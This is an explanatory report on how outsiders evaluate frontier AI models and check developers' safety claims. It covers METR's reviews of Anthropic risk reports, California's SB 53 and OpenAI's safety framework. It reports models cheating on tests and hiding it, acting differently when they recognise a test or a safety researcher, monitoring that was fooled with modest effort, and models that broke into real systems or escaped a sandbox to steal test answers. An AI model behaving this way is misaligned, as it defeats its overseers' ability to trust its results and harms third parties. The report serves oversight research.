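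The rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. If every attempt by GPT-5.4 had gone unnoticed and turned a failure into a pass, its score would have been 14 points too high, nearly three times the average gap that Donahue found between developers' and outsiders' scores. AISI's staff read test records by hand before publishing results, and as far as they know, cheating has not affected the scores they report. This checking takes time, which is often short before a release.

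Neither asking a model whether it cheated nor reading the reasoning it writes out as it works is a reliable way to detect cheating. When asked, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of its own.

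An evaluator that detects cheating on a test must still decide how to score it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and its time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

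| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR usually counts runs in which a model cheats as failures, but this could underrate the model, which might also have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check relied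 partly on the company's own results.

### Models that notice a test

Cheating on a test tends to make a model look more capable than it is. In tests of whether a model tends to deceive or disobey, a more worrying possibility is that the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, somewhat as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the laboratory than on the road.

Leading AI models are surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real conversations, according to a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. When Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model rarely deceived anyone. But Apollo could not rule out that this was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness," Fortune (2025) reported.

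An experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives more direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed passages in its written reasoning that mentioned it might be in a test, and less often when they added such passages to reasoning that had none. Removing the passages may not remove the awareness itself, so the experiment doesn't show how large the full effect is.

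### Models that respond to who is asking

Models can also behave differently depending on who the user is. In a study that the research lab Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude the same tasks and changed only the information about the user. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public.

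The researchers chose four tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference. Claude rated its confidence that it would stick to its choice in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded an AI's answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Each task used about 100 items per identity.

On average, Claude treated the well-known people in AI slightly differently from the general public. With them, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It did not refuse borderline requests any less often. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller for the invented people with AI employers.

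The effects for a few people were much larger than the averages. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects. For the person who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat that person's borderline requests as suspicious.

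Zhong and colleagues then compared this person with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Stated confidence in the model's own behaviour was lower for 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. But the people who have the largest effects can differ between models. In a full repeat with GLM-5.2, safety researchers again produced most of the largest effects, but the person who had ranked first with Claude ranked 45th.

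The researchers first tried a wider set of tasks on a small scale and expanded only those that showed an effect, so the effect sizes are not typical of everything a model does. Most of the tasks also measured how a model describes itself or how it grades, not what it does when something important depends on it. Even so, the effects would be hard for a tester to notice. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of runs and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. With reasoning switched off, its confidence still fell by about the same amount.

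Many tests of a model's behaviour use invented people and companies, and Zhong and colleagues warn that these may miss behaviour that depends on real, important people. Better instructions might reduce the problem for some tasks. The researchers tried four detailed marking guides, and all but the longest closed the gap in grading.

### Why an independent tester has the same problem

Hiring an outside tester doesn't solve these problems. AISI, METR and Apollo are all outside testers, and the models they tested still cheated or may have detected the tests. An outside tester might even see less typical behaviour than the company's own staff would, if the model associates the tester's name or employer with safety research. In the repeat with GLM-5.2, the second-largest overall effect came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The same identity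 ranked only 37th with Claude, so the effect may be specific to GLM-5.2.

Testers can reduce the risk by varying the identities and wording they use, and by reading the records of each run instead of relying on the score. They can also compare test results with what the model does in ordinary use, but they need the developer's help to do that. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and told METR about incidents from OpenAI's internal use of the model, including some in which the model hid its misbehaviour.

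METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested that the company would also notice more serious problems. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that a traditional test before release cannot distinguish a model with fewer faults from one that hides them, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

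METR's access was subject to a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the evaluation before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

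## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about how dangerous its own models are. In a risk report, the company presents evidence from tests, monitoring and its staff's experience, and argues that the risk is at a certain level, such as "very low but not negligible". A reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports each step of the argument, because outsiders cannot rerun an argument the way Epoch AI reran a science test. Much of that evidence is inside the company. METR published three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. It accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but relied more and more on evidence from outside Anthropic's reports.

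### What Anthropic showed its reviewer

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, a critique of that draft by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier safety tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.

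METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's, but one interview is weak evidence.

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards the model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic had been hiding this. The company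 seems to have found the problem because METR asked, so the review helped it both find the problem and report it.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026. Some answers revealed flaws that the risk report had not mentioned. An automated scan of the tasks used to train the model had failed on 4% of them, although staff had done a basic check of those by hand. A test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed also had methodological problems, and the model had probably done worse on it than Anthropic reported. The weaker result made the model slightly less worrying, but the flaws in the test made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the report's other experiments.

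METR also read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public versions and judged whether the cuts were reasonable. In March there were five cuts, and METR thought publishing those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic while telling the public little more about the risk. Without this check, readers could not know whether the missing passages contained trade secrets or bad news.

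### The three reviews compared

METR's first two reviews covered reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third covered only a broader report's section on the risk that AI could automate research and development (R&D).

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
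| Anthropic's claim | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low |
| METR's view of the claim | Agreed, and found the report's evidence sufficient overall | Agreed, but would have been less confident without weeks of public use | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report |
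| Main faults | Too much confidence that the model could not hide bad intentions or recognise tests | Tests that the model might have recognised; little evidence on the upper limit of its abilities | A weak staff survey, a missing answer counted as a "no", and gaps in the argument |

The October review led to substantial revisions. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. None was serious enough to make METR reject the conclusion.

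METR was less satisfied in March. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (harmful aims of its own) from the company's tests, and METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain". METR knew of several kinds of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so they might also have missed more serious misbehaviour. For example, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

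Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do very long and complex work alone was a survey of 16 employees. METR also doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. The same survey became the main subject of the May review.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on the survey because most of the company's tests of how well a model could work alone had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

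Five of them had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different".

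| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | First answers | After follow-up | As Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (below 50%) | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One answer out of 16 would not have changed the conclusion, but the error is informative because readers of the public documents could not have noticed it. METR had stated in its March review that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones, and it learned otherwise only through later correspondence with Anthropic.

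METR had larger objections to the survey's design. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 0.1%, even though 40% is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

The follow-up could also have skewed the result, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the eleven who first answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, the follow-up would not have caught their mistake. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it saw only summaries of the questions and replies.

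The survey's wording pointed in the same direction. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor issues. Even if the 16 employees had been a random sample of staff and had all thought the model was not ready, up to about 17% of all staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

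METR also doubted that people can answer such a question well. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of their guesses about how much a new model they had barely used could do with better tools.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. The survey asked about replacing a researcher completely, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that AI would automate AI research before, say, the design of biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR had not investigated the question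 deeply because it lacked expertise in those other fields.

### A correct conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared some reassuring details, such as examples of the model's mistakes. METR would likely have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

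This matters even though Anthropic got the answer right, because a method can keep giving right answers for a long time only because the answers are easy. Suppose a survey like this one gives a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. If 2% of models are dangerous, about 2% of the reassuring results are wrong. If the share of dangerous models rises to 30%, about 27% of the reassuring results are wrong. The survey could barely distinguish safe models from dangerous ones all along, but its early record didn't reveal this because there were so few dangerous models to miss.

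The evidence that reassured METR also came too late for the most important decision, which was whether to release the model. Months of uneventful public use can show that releasing a model was safe, but nobody has that evidence on the day of release, and there is never any for a model that a company uses only internally.

METR wrote two versions of the May review. The updated one takes account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, so it rates the report's presentation of evidence as sufficient and no longer lists the missing answer as a fault. An appendix explains the difference, and METR recommends that readers use the original. A company is right to correct its report after a review, but people who see only the corrected report will overestimate how reliable the first one was.

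### The pilot with four companies

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without anyone's knowledge. METR concluded that agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

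The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's previous agreements. However, they did approve the release of any non-public information about themselves, and they could also influence what readers learned in two other ways.

A company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another joined and left. The option to leave may also have affected the companies that remained, because METR had to keep each of them willing to continue, and a company that disliked its private report could have left and withdrawn its evidence.

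The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it describes that as a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note.

METR is unusually frank about how its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. It writes that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety or abilities.

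Each of these choices is defensible, and METR stands by its conclusions. But the choices all favour the companies, so the report is probably somewhat gentler than one by an assessor who did not need to be invited back. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on factories for their fees, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its most recent work there, but it still depends on developers for access. METR's openness at least lets readers take this into account.

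Close access also allows tests that reviewing documents cannot replace. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. According to the same report, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

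### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this failure.

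The disclosure is evidence that Anthropic voluntarily reports some embarrassing faults. The blogger thezvi read the document that way in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writing that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. But the fault had lasted eleven months. An independent trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of a risk report, and thezvi noted that the trust had not requested one for this report.

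Outside reviews of parts of the report followed anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more evidence than the first. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

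METR could also compare the public report with the private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main measures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was.

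Neither of METR's reviews covered the sections on chemical and biological weapons, a subject in which METR had said it lacked expertise. SecureBio, which created the virology test in OpenAI's system card, has assessed a recent Anthropic risk report. It had access to non-public data and received answers to its follow-up questions. Risk reports cover such different dangers that one reviewer is unlikely to have the expertise to judge them all.

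### More access and more redaction

The second review was part of a larger project, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

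Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't do much to narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

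The table shows how Anthropic's control over METR's work on its risk reports, and over the November assessment, has varied.

| METR's work | What METR drew on | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Unredacted report, internal material, staff answers | Review before publication to protect confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026 review | Unredacted report, internal material, staff answers | Redaction and veto | Detail in one minor point, which METR rephrased |
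| May 2026 review | Non-public supplement, staff answers | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| October 2026 review | Internal version of the risk report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 assessment | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction only | Most of the key evidence |

The veto was gone by November, as METR had wanted, and METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered. But the more sensitive the evidence METR saw, the more Anthropic had to hide from competitors, so readers got a better-informed judgement but were less able to check it. Brinsa reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A second assessor with the same access could help by confirming METR's reading of the hidden evidence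 without making that evidence public.

Some of METR's later work lacked these terms. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, also without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final text, which Anthropic published in its system card.

### The inquiry into Claude's attacks on real systems

METR has also begun to investigate known failures. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs.

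The search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed them in August because it was gathering material to share with METR, which had not yet analysed anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases that were as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding strong evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

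These corrections came from Anthropic. Its agreement with METR provides for an eight-week independent investigation, which the two can extend. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR assessed in March and May. In both reviews, METR drew some reassurance from the model's uneventful public use. METR could not consider the January attack in either review because Anthropic did not yet know about it. METR may still have been right that a catastrophe was very unlikely, since the attack happened in a private test and Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the other three incidents.

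## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic chose to let METR review its risk reports, but a California law, SB 53, makes some safety practices mandatory. Since January 2026, it has required the largest frontier AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which test results trigger which safeguards. Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The dispute was about a safeguard in OpenAI's framework and an ability for which OpenAI had no robust test.

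### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these large developers must

- write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally;
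- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report "critical safety incidents" to OES within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

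The law is aimed at catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks or compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains and, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it can no longer legally depart from the framework it has published.

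Legislators softened the bill before passing it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025). Another California Legislature analysis lists later changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

A company just large enough to face the full set of duties has about $1.4 million in revenue a day, more than the maximum fine for one violation. Delaying a release for a week to build a missing safeguard could easily cost more than that fine. But the state could seek fines for several violations at once, and bad publicity might hurt a company more than the fine.

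### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do so that the government can check their claims.

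The law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but the law does not let OES or the Attorney General test a model or demand the full results behind a summary. The Attorney General could seek those records in a lawsuit, and developers must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years.

Employees may be a better source of information. The act protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An earlier draft protected contractors too, but the final act does not.

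Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and write that California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating models. Regulators and companies are recruiting from the same small group of experts. One of the report's writers has since moved to OES, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, all organisations that the law affects.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex

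OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, described the rating as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous version.

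The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research, that OpenAI did not appear to have (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that its framework did not require these safeguards for this model and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

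### Two readings of the same table

The disputed passage is a table in the framework with columns for the ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

The risk column does mention long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to mount something like a major cyberattack. The column describes two risks. One is an increase in cyberattacks. The other begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and concerns models that could get around the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to control them.

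In the system card, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the column beside it. If a model is not autonomous enough to create the second risk, the matching safeguard has no purpose. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to first identify how a given deployment could plausibly cause severe harm, then choose safeguards accordingly.

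The Midas Project's reading follows the text more closely. The safeguards column explicitly limits the requirement to large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could have added a condition for autonomy in the same way but did not. A separate table covers long-range autonomy and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any area. If the safeguards line under cybersecurity applies only to autonomous models, as OpenAI's reading suggests, it adds very little to that table.

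The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should document a model's lack of autonomy as part of meeting the requirement, rather than treat it as a reason to skip the requirement.

Before the dispute, at least one outsider had read the table the same way as the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

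The Midas Project has the better case on the wording, though OpenAI's reading is plausible enough that a court might accept it. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to clarify them.

### An ability that OpenAI could not test

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends safeguards to the company's leaders.

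The evidence on the model's long-horizon autonomy was mixed. It completed none of the realistic, multi-stage attacks set by Irregular, an outside security firm. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw it still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that simulated attacks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. In one of these, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and finished the attack. This skill is relevant to the risk in OpenAI's table, but hacking was the assigned task, so the result doesn't show that the model would attack OpenAI's own monitoring.

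OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways.

| Question about GPT-5.3-Codex | What OpenAI knew | What it assumed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it High in cybersecurity? | It passed the thresholds, but this was not proof | Yes, because OpenAI could not rule it out | Safeguards against misuse applied |
| Does it have long-range autonomy? | There was no robust test, and substitute tests did not show it | No, because OpenAI had no evidence of it | Safeguards against misalignment did not apply |

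How a company treats inconclusive results can matter more than the test. Suppose a test of 100 dangerous models detects the danger in 30, wrongly clears 10 and is inconclusive for 60. The miss rate is 10% if the company treats inconclusive results as dangerous and 70% if it treats them as safe.

OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm and would not be adequate for the report the misalignment safeguards require. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether the requirement applied.

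OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the tests and interpreted both. A reviewer with full access could have checked whether OpenAI reported its substitute tests accurately, but could not have settled the question without a better test of autonomy.

### Which framework the law enforces

SB 53 requires a company to follow its "frontier AI framework", which may not have been the Preparedness Framework in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under the California law. It is undated, so it is unclear whether it was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. If it was, OpenAI could have violated the Preparedness Framework without violating the framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

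The two documents describe the High level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but the legal one does not tie that level to specific safeguards. In it, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of the levels for loss of control as exploratory. A similar accusation would be hard to make under the legal document because it contains no specific requirement that OpenAI could break. OpenAI says it has two documents because the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law and uses different definitions.

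Anthropic also has two safety documents, according to the Midas Project's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thinner document for legal purposes and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

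Gallagher describes other cases in which developers interpreted their own rules in their favour. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. In February 2026 Google released an upgrade that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, and initially relied on the earlier model's safety evaluations. Google later said it had run more evaluations.

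A company has a reason to write a vaguer framework if the framework will be legally binding. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball defends the law on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. That is a reason for legislators not to write the standards, but it does not explain why each company should judge its own.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

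In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had escaped from a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

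The attack shows that the combination of abilities in OpenAI's table became real within six months. It does not prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was an older and probably less capable model.

It also started a new argument over how OpenAI's framework defines the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston thought the models appeared to have reached that level, though Johnston acknowledged that another part of the definition, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels", left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but promised a technical report after a review with outside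 advisers.

The following month, OpenAI did act on its own assessment of a model. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, and that it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing had caused costly delays to its research. So a company can apply safety rules even when they delay its own research, though outsiders could not check whether pausing only some of the work was enough.

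SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Whether the escape qualifies is debatable, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception.

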